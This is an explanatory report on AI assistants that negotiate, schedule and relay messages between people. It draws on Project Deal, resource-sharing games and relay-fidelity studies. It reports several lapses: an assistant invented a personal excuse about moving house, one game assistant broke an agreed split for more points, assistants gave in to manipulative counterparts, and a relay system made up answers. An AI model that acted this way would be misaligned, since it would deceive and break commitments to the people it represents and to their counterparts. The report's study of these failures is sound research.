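Which effect matters more probably depends on what the dispute is about. Someone selling a car to a stranger loses little if their assistant flatters their negotiating skills, but could lose thousands if it gives in on the price. When two brothers argue about who neglected their mother, there may be no terms to concede, and the main danger is that each assistant sides with the brother it represents. Ana and Ben have both problems because they need to agree on a date and keep working together.

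Timing may matter too. Echoing became more likely as conversations between assistants got longer, while Pan and colleagues found that assistants in touch with a simulated user were more likely to present a flexible preference as a fixed demand. An assistant might therefore be too tough just after talking to Ana and too soft an hour later, after many messages with the other side. This is a guess from two separate experiments, neither of which measured both effects.

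No published experiment seems to have put two sycophantic assistants between two real people in a dispute. Cheng and colleagues studied real conflicts, but the other person never took part. The assistants in the echoing study and PrincipalBench did not represent real people. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), people played sellers in a dispute with a buyer, but with a single mediator, either an AI or another person.

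Huq and colleagues probably came closest. In the political discussions they studied, suggestions that reinforced people's own views made groups' opinions move apart faster, which fits the idea that flattery at every end hardens a dispute. But the participants read each other's messages and chose what to send, so the tools had no chance to concede anything on their behalf.

Researchers could separate the two effects by recruiting pairs of people with a real disagreement and varying how much each assistant flatters its own user and how easily it gives in to the other assistant. They could then ask each person who was at fault and what the two had agreed. For example, Ana might answer that Ben had promised the report in time for her client, while Ben might answer that she had given him until Wednesday.

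## Letting two assistants settle a matter

If Ana and Ben leave the next deadline to their assistants and read only the outcome, the assistants have to find a date that suits both people, agree on it, and act on it. Few experiments have let assistants do all of this for real people. The most complete is Anthropic's Project Deal, in which employees' assistants bought and sold belongings for them without anyone's approval.

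### A week of trading at Anthropic

In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office and gave each $100 to trade with. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their assistant to behave. Each person's answers became their assistant's instructions.

The assistants traded in one of the company's Slack channels. Software picked one assistant at a time at random, and on its turn the assistant could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. The assistants bargained in ordinary language and couldn't go back to the people they represented with questions. Anthropic says it doesn't think people should use assistants this way outside an experiment.

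The company ran four versions of the market in parallel, with the same people and interviews. In two of them, every assistant used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Participants didn't know how the markets differed, or which one would count, until they had answered a survey about the results of all four.

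The market whose deals were carried out used only Opus. Its assistants made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items, and people then brought in the goods and swapped them. They rated the fairness of individual deals at about 4 on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

### When one assistant is better than the other

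In the two mixed markets, some people had Opus as their assistant and others had Haiku, which is weaker. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These differences were about 12% to 13% of the average price, which was about $20. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 in a market where Opus sold it and $38 in another where Haiku did. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. The price differences could be slightly too high because the comparison includes only items that sold, and Opus may have found more eager trading partners.

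The people who lost out didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results from Opus and 11 preferred those from Haiku. That split could easily be chance, though 28 people may be too few to reveal a modest preference. The markets also produced different sets of goods, and someone might reasonably prefer a book they wanted to an extra $5. But someone who gets $38 for a broken bike may just be glad to be rid of it, and outside an experiment they would never learn about the $65.

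Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a smaller gap. In simulated haggling over retail goods, buyers with weaker assistants paid around 2% more than when the two sides were evenly matched. New goods have a list price that both assistants can start from, which may limit how badly the weaker one does, but a used bike or a deadline has no such price. The article also describes a costlier failure, in which a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone and the assistant bought one for $900, a discount on the usual $1,000.

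On 5 December 2026, Yale publicized a newer comparison, an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models. According to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), the announcement did not name the models or the winner.

### Tough instructions and missing facts

Some participants in Project Deal asked their assistants to bargain hard, while others wanted their colleagues to think they were nice. This made little difference to the results. Aggressive sellers were not significantly more likely to sell an item, and aggressive buyers didn't pay less. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for the items they sold, but their asking prices had also been about $26 higher, and once Anthropic accounted for that, the difference was about a dollar and not significant.

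The assistants were following their instructions. One employee asked for an assistant that negotiated like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it haggled in that style over a bike, a painting and a toy dog.

This seems to conflict with *Advancing AI Negotiations*, where cold assistants tended to do worse and dominant ones were especially good at claiming value for themselves. But the entrants there designed and refined their instructions to win a tournament of more than 180,000 negotiations, while Anthropic's employees mentioned a preference in a short chat. With only 69 employees, small effects would also be hard to detect. Anthropic's result is a reason to doubt that "be tough" achieves much, but it is weak evidence about the effect of careful instructions like Ana's mandate.

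Missing facts caused more obvious trouble. One man's assistant bought him the same snowboard he already owned. Anthropic was impressed that Claude had guessed his taste so well from so little information, but the man would have spotted the duplication as soon as he saw the listing.

Another assistant, arranging for its principal to spend a free day with a colleague's dog, excused a slow reply by saying that "life got busy with moving into my new place", though there was no new place. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. The outing went ahead with the dog, so no harm was done. But if Ana's assistant excused a late answer this way, Ben might ask her at lunch how the move had gone.

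Anthropic's sequel, *Project Swap* (2026), studied missing information more closely. Employees in six offices each gave away a book, and after chatting with them for about five minutes, their assistants traded the books to find each person one they would enjoy. Participants also ranked ten books, and the assistants' rankings agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs, or about 27 of 45. Guessing would get 22 or 23. Anthropic calls the result surprisingly good for such a short chat.

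The assistants traded well, but they didn't know enough about the people they represented, which was the main reason the market fell short. When Anthropic reran the trading dozens of times with other models and instructions, the choice of model again affected the negotiations more than the instructions did.

Both experiments had friendly conditions. Project Deal's participants were volunteers from the company that makes Claude, and they traded with colleagues using money the company had given them. Half the items sold for $12 or less. Every assistant was a Claude model, and nobody had much reason to cheat. People might mind a bad deal on their rent more, especially if the landlord's assistant came from another company and was told to maximize income.

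### Good answers alone, worse ones together

Haggling over a bike is mostly about the price, but colleagues often have to divide several things that each of them needs in different amounts. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) introduces a game to test whether two models can do this.

Two assistants share limited resources such as wood, stone and gold. Each has private projects that turn particular combinations of these into points. For example, a project might need one stone and five wood and earn nine points. Each assistant can send the other up to five messages, and then they submit their purchases separately. If together they claim more of any resource than there is, both score zero for that round. A game has four rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 games in total, or 2,880 exchanges. The games covered every pairing, including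 each model against itself.

The researchers kept only problems that each model could solve by itself on the first attempt when it saw both sides' projects. So when a pair failed, it wasn't because the problem was too hard for either model alone.

They also varied how much the two sides' aims conflicted. In the hardest condition, the best possible joint score was only half of what the two would earn if each could have its ideal purchases. They ran further games in which the models couldn't send messages, to find out what talking contributed.

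| Conflict between the two sides' aims | Share of the best joint score, without messages | Share of the best joint score, with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 18.0% | 63.2% |
| Moderate | 29.0% | 75.3% |
| None | 56.8% | 87.2% |

Messages helped most when aims conflicted, largely because they stopped the assistants from claiming the same resources. Without messages, nearly four in five of the hardest rounds ended with both sides scoring zero. Even with messages, only 33.0% of the hardest rounds reached the best joint result, compared with 70.2% of rounds in which the aims didn't conflict at all.

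Pairs of different models sometimes did better than either model paired with a copy of itself. Under strong conflict, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini together reached 79.8% of the best score, compared with 63.7% for two Sonnets and 68.2% for two GPT-5 minis. This is mildly good news for Ana and Ben if they use different companies' assistants. The advantage shrank when there was less conflict, and a weak model then tended to worsen a stronger one's results.

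### Four ways to lose an agreement

Yao and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to failures of grounding and describe four, all of which could happen at work. Suppose Ana and Ben share ten hours of an analyst's time each week, and their assistants divide it up.

The assistants may lose their shared history. If Ana's assistant starts a new session on Monday, it may have no record of what it arranged on Friday. When the researchers wiped one side's memory after each round, Qwen pairs reached the best result 7.7 percentage points less often and GPT-5 mini pairs 6.3 points less often. Sonnet pairs did no worse, perhaps because they used more of their available messages to work things out again.

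The assistants may also stick to an early proposal. The models nearly always changed their approach after a round in which both scored zero. But when they scored above zero but below what they could have, they repeated the same split 29.2% of the time. A division of the analyst's hours that was good enough in the first week could therefore last for months.

Equal splits are another shortcut. The two sides took equal amounts of a shared resource in 12.5% of rounds, and almost half of those rounds missed the best result. For example, if Ana's analysis takes six hours and Ben's charts take four, giving them five hours each leaves Ana unable to finish and Ben with an hour he doesn't need.

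In the fourth failure, the assistants agree on amounts and then one of them buys different amounts. In one round there were ten units of stone and ten of wood. One assistant proposed taking two stone and eight wood, leaving eight stone and two wood for the other. The other accepted and bought exactly that. The first then worked out its purchase from scratch. In its private notes, it recalled roughly how much stone the other would take, but not how they had split the wood. It calculated that ten wood would let it complete its best project twice, and bought all ten. Their purchases added up to twelve wood when only ten were available, so both scored zero. Under the agreed plan, each would have earned nine points.

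Yao and colleagues think the model failed to connect the amounts to its earlier promise. The notes support this, since an assistant that remembered the deal wouldn't need to guess what the other side had taken. In another game, an assistant proposed taking six stone, and the other agreed. It then announced that it would take all ten because that earned more, which looks more like going back on a deal than forgetting one. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't fully separated the two explanations. An AI model that labeled the rounds found a broken agreement in 17.1% of them, but this figure is rough because the model's labels matched human labels only moderately well.

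To test whether the assistants just needed more information, Qwen and GPT-5 mini were paired in 120 games in which both could see each other's projects from the start. The joint score rose from 79.6% to 85.3% of the maximum, and wasteful equal splits almost disappeared. But the pairs reached the best result no more often than before, broken agreements were about as common, and the share of poor splits that they repeated rose from 23.1% to 46.7%. They seem to have stopped looking for a better plan once they had a workable one.

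*Project Swap* identified missing information as the main problem, which is compatible with the finding from the game. Anthropic's assistants didn't know enough about their principals. The models in the game had a precise list of what their side wanted, but still had trouble making a plan with somebody else and keeping to it. Ana can fix the first problem with a better brief. For the second, Yao and colleagues suggest building in aids that hold an assistant to its commitments. A simple version would save the agreed terms and make the assistant read them before it acts, though nobody tested this in the game.

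No people played, so the study can't show whether two colleagues would have divided the wood better. It also didn't include the companies' flagship models and allowed each side only five messages.

### What a person would have noticed

People in a conversation notice confusion without trying to. If Ben normally writes a paragraph and this time answers "fine", Ana may wonder what is wrong and ring him, while her assistant would probably record that he had accepted.

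Some evidence suggests that models respond less than people do to the circumstances of a negotiation. *LLM Rationalis?* compared human negotiators with four language models and found that people adapted smoothly to the situation and worked out the other side's position and strategy. The models tended to fix on one extreme of the range in which a deal was possible, regardless of their bargaining power.

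Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes AI agents as working together efficiently when one can use another like a tool, with a clear request and a clear result, but stumbling when they have to treat each other as lasting peers with separate goals and no one in charge. For example, an assistant can use Ben's assistant like a tool to get last month's figures, but has to deal with it as a peer to agree on a fair deadline.

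With no person present, there is also nobody to correct a false belief the two assistants share. If both wrongly take "Thursday" to mean Thursday of next week, every later message will still make sense to them. Ana and Ben will discover the mistake when one of them turns up with a report and the other doesn't.

### Booking meetings and buying things

Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* tests newer models on two everyday tasks. In one, an assistant manages its user's calendar for a day, and another person's assistant asks for a meeting. The two people always share at least three free times, but the user's favorite times are the other person's least favorite. The first request always clashes with something already on the user's calendar. In the other task, the assistant buys a product from a seller's assistant.

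Microsoft scored how much of the available value each assistant won for its user. For a purchase, this amounts to:

score = (buyer's highest price − price paid) / (buyer's highest price − seller's lowest price)

If Ana would pay up to $100 and the seller would take $60, a price of $80 scores 0.5 and a price of $98 scores 0.05.

GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash nearly always booked the meeting or completed the purchase. But all four scored close to zero as buyers, which means they paid almost as much as their users were willing to. They scored higher on meetings, though their average score was still below the midpoint.

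In 95% of purchases, GPT-4.1 got a poor price without properly gathering information or bargaining. The three newer models usually did both, but still got a poor price in roughly 90% of purchases. Extra instructions to consult every source and argue for the user helped GPT-5.4 most, raising its score by 0.21 for meetings and 0.12 for purchases. They hardly helped GPT-4.1.

Unequal models can't explain all of the seller's advantage. The seller was always Gemini 3 Flash, and it still did better when the buyer was also Gemini 3 Flash with a higher reasoning setting. The seller always made the first offer, and set it above the buyer's limit, which may have raised the final price. First offers also mattered in Microsoft's earlier simulated market, where assistants accepted the first proposal they received up to 93% of the time. Having each side open half the negotiations would show how much of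 the seller's advantage came from going first.

Models can bargain much better than this in other settings. *PieArena* (2026) used business-school negotiation cases in 167 sessions between people at an elite school and more than 25,000 negotiations by models. It found that leading models performed at the level of MBA students. The poor purchases in Microsoft's test were therefore probably due partly to the test's roles and rules.

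Microsoft's score also counts every concession as a loss, which suits a purchase from a stranger better than a meeting with a colleague. Ana may be happy to take Ben's preferred slot this week because he took hers last week. The company acknowledges that pushing too hard can damage a relationship, and that the benchmark treats each meeting as a one-off. Real scheduling is also easier than the test, since there is often a time that both people like. The companies that build assistants have not yet settled how hard an assistant should push. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Anthropic has been asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the other side.

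Microsoft tested how AI assistants schedule meetings and buy things when the other side's assistant tries to manipulate them. When scheduling, all the models except Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely refused to deal with the manipulative assistant, and they accepted meeting times that were much worse for their users. They refused more often when buying something. A pushy request may be harder to recognize when it looks like ordinary friendliness between colleagues.

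Assistants may also explain too much when scheduling. An assistant has to reveal when its user is busy, but seldom why. *CalBench* (2026) tests for this by giving each calendar entry a private reason that the assistants don't need in order to find a time, then checking whether they leaked it. It also checks whether the meeting ended up in the same slot in everyone's calendar, which would catch the kind of broken agreement that lost both sides their points in the resource game.

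A sample exchange in *PiSAs* (2026) shows how little an assistant may need to say. A coordinator asks whether Avi is free on Wednesday at three, and invites any constraints, preferences or other context. Avi's assistant identifies itself as an AI, says he is free, and adds that it knows of no conflicts. If Avi hates afternoon meetings but never told his assistant, the coordinator won't learn this from the exchange and may book the meeting anyway.

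### What speed and reach are worth

Project Deal gives a rough idea of the time assistants can save. The 69 interviews took less than 690 minutes in total, or under four minutes for each of the 186 deals the assistants then made. Two colleagues could easily spend longer than that discussing one used bike. This figure doesn't include the time spent collecting the goods.

The assistants also made deals that people might never have bothered with. One offered 19 ping-pong balls for sale, and another, whose principal had told it to buy itself a present for under $5, offered $3 for them. Shahidi and colleagues argue that assistants would attempt things too minor for people to spend time on, and this is a small example. Not all such deals are useful.

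The savings shrink if people try to keep up with what their assistants do. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many built tools to monitor the agents instead. Anthropic uses AI far more than most workplaces, but the same difficulty would arise anywhere assistants write faster than people can read. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Google DeepMind, 2025) expects agents to trade and coordinate on a scale and at a speed that people can't directly oversee, and warns that this could worsen inequality. The unnoticed gap between Opus and Haiku is a small example of how that could start.

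Ana and Ben could save time by letting their assistants schedule a meeting. The assistants could check every free slot in both calendars in seconds, and a bad choice is easy to fix by moving the meeting. They are less suited to dividing the analyst's hours, because they may not have full information about what each person needs, and the first division is unlikely to be changed. Ana and Ben would probably divide the hours better themselves in a five-minute talk once a month, and the assistants could handle the bookings that follow.

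## Checking that the exchange was faithful

Suppose the two assistants have settled the date of the next report. Ana's assistant tells her that Ben will deliver it on Thursday. Ben's tells him that Ana would like it on Thursday if he can manage it. If surveyed, both would probably give the exchange the highest rating, because each knows only one version and both versions are pleasant. Similarly, people in Project Deal whose weaker assistants got them worse prices rated their deals just as fair.

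Readers' opinions of a text are also a poor guide to its accuracy. Ghafouri and Ferrara asked people to read either an original text or a version that had gone through 100 AI relays. When the original was very tentative, readers of the relayed version rated the text's level of confidence as more appropriate than readers of the original did (4.74 against 3.72 out of 7). With a news article, readers of the relayed version answered 42% of factual questions correctly, compared with 81% for the original. They sensed that it was less informative but could not know which facts were missing. Two rewrites would do much less damage than 100, but Ben would have the same difficulty.

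### Preventing misunderstandings and catching them

*Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) combines accounts of misunderstanding from nine fields, including linguistics, psychology and engineering. A difference between what one person meant and what the other understood matters only if it would change what the other person does, commits to or concludes. By this standard, it matters if Ben's assistant changes "by Thursday" to "on Thursday if possible", but not if it leaves out Ana's good wishes.

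The taxonomy lists eleven mechanisms. Eight, such as an ambiguous phrase or a wrong assumption about what the other person knows, usually create a misunderstanding. Two usually make an existing one worse: a medium that removes tone or context, and the habit of blaming someone's character for a badly worded message. The last is a failure of repair, in which nobody checks or corrects anything. It determines whether anyone discovers a misunderstanding, but doesn't create one.

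Abbaschian argues that preventing misunderstandings and detecting them are separate tasks, and that an assistant can improve one while making the other worse. Suppose that when Ana and Ben write for themselves, they misunderstand each other in 10 of every 100 messages and catch 8 of those misunderstandings. With assistants, they misunderstand each other in 5 and catch 1. The assistants halved the number of misunderstandings but doubled the number that nobody notices, from 2 to 4.

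These numbers are invented, but there are reasons to expect people to catch fewer. In a survey of twelve languages cited by Abbaschian, people stopped about once every 1.4 minutes to sort out a problem with hearing or understanding. In another study, people did this less often when they knew the words came from an artificial agent. Nobody has checked whether independent readers using the taxonomy would classify the same misunderstandings the same way.

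The information lost depends on the assistant's job. An assistant that summarizes Ana's email doesn't change what she wrote, but Ben no longer sees cues such as a single blunt line from someone who usually writes three paragraphs. An assistant that writes her email relies on assumptions about what Ben knows, which Ana never sees. It might write "the usual deadline", which means Thursday to her and Friday to him. When assistants relay messages between them, Ana doesn't see Ben's reaction and Ben doesn't see her words, so neither can notice a mistake. A satisfaction survey might not distinguish between these three cases.

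Abbaschian illustrates the last problem with an invented head of state who asks an assistant to write to the defence ministry, without saying whether the ministry should prepare for an action or take it. The assistant chooses the more drastic reading. The ministry's assistant takes the letter for an order, and the minister, seeing no hedges in the summary, assumes the order is urgent. Each mistake is ordinary, but nobody gets a chance to ask what the head of state meant.

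### An assistant that answers for the sender

One proposed solution is to let the recipient question the sender's assistant. *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (Rafi, Krishnamurthy and Balu, 2025) describes a version called LAAC, short for "LLM as a Communicator". One part of the system interviews the sender, a second turns the interview into structured notes that the sender can correct, and a third answers the recipient's questions from those notes. Ben could then ask the system what Ana meant, even when she was busy.

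The LAAC study tested three things, using academic papers and Claude models. The first was whether the notes captured what the sender meant. An expert played a published paper's author in the interview, and the notes were then compared with the paper. Across five computer science papers, the notes were about 85–90% accurate for abstracts and main contributions, but only 60–70% accurate for detailed methods and statistics. A result of 94.3% might become "high accuracy", much as Ana's "Thursday at 5 p.m." might become "this week".

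Rafi and colleagues' second test checked whether the same interview always produced the same notes. They processed one transcript ten times with different randomness settings, and a limitation mentioned in the interview appeared in only seven of the ten sets of notes. With lower randomness, the notes were more consistent, but they sometimes lost nuance.

Finally, they asked the system 50 questions. It answered accurately 82% of the time when the notes directly contained the answer. When they didn't, it made up a plausible answer 31% of the time. This is the most worrying result for Ana, because Ben is likely to ask whether she would really leave, and her notes may not cover that.

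This test was small and preliminary, and Rafi and colleagues don't report how many of the 50 questions were unanswerable. A research paper also contains far more detail than an email about a deadline. The percentages are therefore only rough. The researchers recommend that senders confirm the notes before anyone else can use them, and that each note link to the statement it came from. Both ideas would also work for ordinary messages.

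### Checks on a single message

Read-back means restating a message to its sender so that the sender can confirm or correct it. Pilots do this with instructions from air traffic controllers. *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information* describes a trial at three health care organizations, where people who received laboratory results by phone had to repeat them. In 822 calls, read-back exposed and corrected 29 errors (3.5%). It took an average of 12.8 seconds per call, or about six minutes for each error caught.

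Once Ana has approved the draft, a read-back from her own assistant adds little. For her to catch mistakes in how Ben's assistant read her message, it would have to send her the exact summary it gave him. A new paraphrase wouldn't be enough, because the assistant might include her ultimatum there after leaving it out of Ben's summary, just as the limitation in the LAAC test was sometimes included and sometimes left out.

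The closest tested equivalent comes from translation. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, asked 65 physicians who knew no Chinese whether they would give patients machine-translated discharge instructions. Some saw each translation turned back into English, while others saw a computer's rating of its quality. For one badly translated instruction about two antibiotics, 94% of those who saw the back-translation correctly withheld it, compared with 53% of those who saw the rating.

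Back-translation was better at exposing the dangerous errors, but only the ratings improved the physicians' decisions overall, once the researchers accounted for the physicians' confidence. Translating a text back can also add new mistakes or hide old ones by accidentally fixing them. An exact copy of Ben's summary avoids this problem. Mehandru and colleagues also cite a study in which back-translation made people booking a hotel in a foreign language more confident without improving the translations. A read-back could likewise reassure Ana even if she has only skimmed it.

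People often skip this kind of check. In *Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products*, trauma teams confirmed only 111 of 151 spoken orders for medication. The 92 surgical staff surveyed for *Introducing standardized “readbacks” to improve patient safety in surgery* thought read-backs reduced errors, but named lack of time as a main barrier. Software can send every read-back automatically, but Ana still has to read them, so it should probably send them only for messages that contain a demand, a promise or a deadline.

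A second check is to keep the original message beside the summary. It takes little storage, and linking each line of the summary to the matching sentence makes checking quick. This catches errors in the summary but not in the message itself, because the "original" Ben sees was drafted by Ana's assistant. If that assistant introduced the phrase "may need to rethink", a summary that repeats it will match the draft and still misrepresent what Ana meant. Links also don't reveal omissions, since an ultimatum left out of the summary has no line for Ben to click. To find omissions, he would have to read a whole message now and then.

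Ben needs only a few extra seconds to read demands and promises quoted word for word. *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026) gives the example of a user telling an assistant to "use type hints everywhere" in code. A summary kept the preference for type hints but lost "everywhere", while a system that stored the user's own words kept that word. The assistant still has to recognize which sentences are demands.

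An exact quotation can also be ambiguous. Abbaschian discusses the 1977 Tenerife disaster, in which a pilot radioed that the plane was "now at takeoff". The pilot meant that it had started its takeoff run, but the controller understood that it was waiting at the takeoff position. The plane hit another, and 583 people died. Repeating the pilot's words exactly would not have exposed the misunderstanding. Ana's read-back would be more useful if Ben's assistant also stated its interpretation of what Ben has to do and by when.

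When a message has two plausible meanings, Ben's assistant should send a question back to Ana. This can catch ambiguity and gaps in her brief, which careful copying cannot fix. It can also correct false information, such as the wrong name Zeng planted, which Ana would need only seconds to correct. Asking delays Ben and interrupts Ana. Ben also needs to know whether the answer came from Ana or from her assistant.

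Ana and Ben should talk directly when a mistake would be hard to undo, or when feelings are important to the message. In experiments by Ghafouri and Ferrara, a model still classified 96% of anxious posts as anxious after 100 relays between AIs. After one more step, in which an AI rewrote the posts for a human reader, the figure fell to 27%, and most of the posts had become hopeful. For angry posts, it fell from 94% to 59%. Ben's assistant may therefore be most likely to lose Ana's anger or worry when it reports to him.

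A conversation takes more time than the other checks, and both people have to be free. It can also fail, as in one of Abbaschian's examples, where a clinician thinking of internal bleeding tells a colleague that a patient has "some abdominal discomfort", and the colleague assumes ordinary pain after surgery. But in a conversation, either person can ask the other what they meant and get an immediate answer.

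### An audit of 200 messages

These checks protect individual messages but don't measure how often an assistant gets them wrong. As Abbaschian points out, most evidence about misunderstandings comes from those that somebody noticed and corrected. Finding the rest takes a record of the exchange and an independent standard of what the sender meant. A company that builds or buys assistants could provide both with a small audit:

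1. Write 200 briefs and record the correct stance, demand and deadline for each. Some should have no demand or no deadline, to reveal whether the assistants invent one.
2. Give each brief to the sender's assistant and save the message it writes.
3. Put the message in a realistic inbox, let the recipient's assistant read it, and save exactly what it tells the recipient.
4. Ask people who have seen neither the brief nor the message to read the summary and answer three questions. Where does the sender stand, what does the sender want, and by when?
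5. Count a message as having survived only if all three answers are correct.

People should do the scoring because a model could miss the same errors the assistants miss. The stance preservation rate, for example, depends on a model's reading of each argument. Zeng used a model to score, but kept the same strong one throughout and never showed it the original brief, which kept bad relaying from being confused with bad scoring. Human scorers should likewise all get the same instructions and see the texts in random order.

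If 150 of the 200 messages survive, the estimate is 75%. The usual margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) ≈ 0.06

The true rate is therefore probably between 69% and 81%, but only for messages like those in the audit. An audit of mostly ultimatums would be little help in estimating the rate for messages about lunch plans. Using 200 different messages is better than running 50 messages four times each, because repeats of the same message tend to succeed or fail together.

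The three questions should also have separate scores. If the stance, demand and deadline each independently survived in 91% of messages, all three would survive in about 75% (0.91 × 0.91 × 0.91). The margin of error is wider for smaller groups. With five stances and 40 messages for each, it would be about 13 points per stance.

Ana can try a simpler version by asking Ben what he understood from her last ten messages. Even if he got all ten right, the two assistants could still be failing on about a quarter of messages, because a pair that succeeds 74% of the time would get ten in a row right about once in 20 tries.

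### Telling writing errors from reading errors

To find out which assistant is responsible, a second group of people should answer the same questions about the messages, before the recipient's assistant has summarized them. The results might look like this:

| | Summary correct | Summary wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Message correct** | 146 | 34 |
| **Message wrong** | 4 | 16 |

In this invented example, the sender's assistant got 20 of 200 messages wrong, or 10%. The recipient's assistant then misreported 34 of the 180 correct messages, or 19%, so the company should work on the reading first. In four cases, the message was wrong but the summary was correct, perhaps because the recipient's assistant made a lucky guess or found the right date in an earlier email. An audit that scored only the summaries would miss these four writing errors.

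In the 16 cases where both the message and the summary were wrong, if they contain the same mistake, the recipient's assistant accurately passed on an error. If the mistakes differ, both assistants may have failed. The company could also have another company's assistant summarize the same messages. Mistakes that appear in both assistants' summaries probably come from the assistant that wrote the messages.

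Zeng's results show why it is worth scoring each step. In most formats, the strong model lost only a few facts when it first turned the brief into a message, and almost none in later copies. The weak model kept losing facts in later copies.

The scorers will sometimes be wrong too, and they will disagree with each other, as the readers in *Stance Drift* did. Three people could score each text and settle disagreements by majority, but 200 messages and 200 summaries would then take 1,200 readings, or 20 hours at one minute each. The scorers should also read some messages that people wrote themselves. If they misread 10% of those, the assistants may not have caused all of the 25% loss.

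Finally, the scorers should note whether each failure would have changed what the recipient did. If Ben hears Wednesday instead of Thursday, he delivers the report a day early, but if he hears Friday, he delivers it a day late and Ana leaves the project.

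## Who answers when an assistant misrepresents someone

An audit can show which assistant made an error, but people still have to decide who should apologize, pay or put it right. That depends partly on where the error arose. Four kinds could affect Ana and Ben:

| Where the error arises | Example | Who could have prevented it | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's brief | She writes that three reports were late, when only one was | Ana | Ben, whom the message wrongly accuses, and then Ana, when he corrects her |
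| Her assistant's draft | It adds that the client has complained about Ben, which is untrue | The company that makes her assistant, or Ana if she approves messages | Ben at first, then Ana when he finds out |
| Ben's assistant's summary | It leaves out her ultimatum | The company that makes his assistant, or Ben if he opens the original | Both, because he can't act on a warning he never got |
| An agreement between the assistants | Hers accepts Wednesday, which is past her limit | The company that makes her assistant, or Ana if she insists on approving dates | Ana if the agreement stands, or Ben if she backs out after he has planned around it |

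If the error is in Ana's brief, she made it and can correct it. The other cases are harder. When Ben's assistant leaves the ultimatum out of his summary, Ana may have done everything right. She never sees the summary and has no contract with the company that makes his assistant. When her assistant accepts Wednesday, either she or Ben will lose out, although neither chose that date.

### Who stands behind the words

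In *Footing* (1979), the sociologist Erving Goffman split the speaker of a sentence into three roles. The animator utters the words, the author composes them, and the principal is the person whose position the words express and who is committed to them. One person usually fills all three roles, but when a press secretary reads out a speechwriter's text for a minister, each of them fills one.

If Ana types her own email, she is its author, animator and principal. If her assistant writes and sends it, the assistant is the author and animator, and Ana is the principal. Ben's assistant then writes a new sentence, such as "Ana would like the report on time." The author of that sentence is Ben's assistant, which Ana never instructed, but Ben still takes her to be the principal.

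The person an assistant acts for isn't always the principal in Goffman's sense, the one whose position the words express. In Project Deal, an assistant made up a story about moving house, though the person it acted for had never made that claim. The story had an author and an animator but no real principal, and the reader had no way of knowing this.

There is reason to treat a sentence by Ana's assistant as hers if she approved it, if her instructions reasonably cover it, or if she led Ben to believe that the assistant speaks for her. The law on human representatives makes similar distinctions.

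### Whether a machine can assert something

Asserting something takes more than producing a sentence. If a colleague tells Ben that the client has complained, she vouches for it, so he can ask her how she knows and blame her if it is false. Philosophers disagree about whether software could ever vouch for a claim in this way.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that only people are accountable for what a language model writes. To make a commitment, speakers need a place in a social practice where others can challenge them, sanction them and stop taking their word. A model has no such place, and neither greater capability nor good test results would give it one, because it comes from other people.

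Fenoglio also describes the opposing view, that a machine could in principle be a moral agent if its organization were complex enough and it could reason, interact and make normative judgments. Other skeptics reply that current systems lack consciousness or can't act for reasons. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give software the standing it now lacks.

Even if software can't assert anything itself, people may be able to assert things through it. When a railway's computer announces that a train is canceled, the railway has told its passengers so, although no employee typed the words. Ana could likewise assert through her assistant that the report is due on Thursday. It is harder to say she asserted the client's complaint, which she neither believed nor authorized. If she didn't, Ben would have received an apparent assertion that nobody made.

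The case of two assistants raises a further difficulty for Fenoglio, who holds that a model's output has practical standing only once people take it up. Suppose Ana's and Ben's assistants agree at ten in the morning on the sale of a bike, and Ana and Ben don't look until five. In many places, Ana and Ben could have a binding contract from ten. Fenoglio could reply that people took up the output in advance, by making the law and switching the assistants on. This seems reasonable, but it means someone can be committed to a sentence that no person has read.

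For now, both views have much the same practical result. An assistant has no money to pay Ben and no career to lose, so a person or a company has to answer for it, though the philosophical dispute doesn't settle which one.

### Blaming the software, and hiding behind it

People sometimes blame the software anyway. In *AI as a Moral Crumple Zone*, Hohenstein and Jung (2020) compared four groups of participants, whose conversations either succeeded or failed and took place on either an ordinary messaging app or one that offered AI-generated smart replies. When a conversation with smart replies failed, participants put some of the blame on the AI and held the other person less responsible. When it succeeded, they didn't think the AI had played an active part.

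The term "moral crumple zone" originally described a human operator taking the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. In this experiment the reverse happened, and the software protected the person from blame. If Ben blames Ana's assistant for a clumsy message, that may protect their friendship, but it could also spare Ana from apologizing for something she should have checked.

The people in the experiment could read every message and chose their own replies. With an assistant at each end, Ben could blame Ana, her assistant, his own assistant or either company. No experiment seems to have measured how people divide blame among that many parties.

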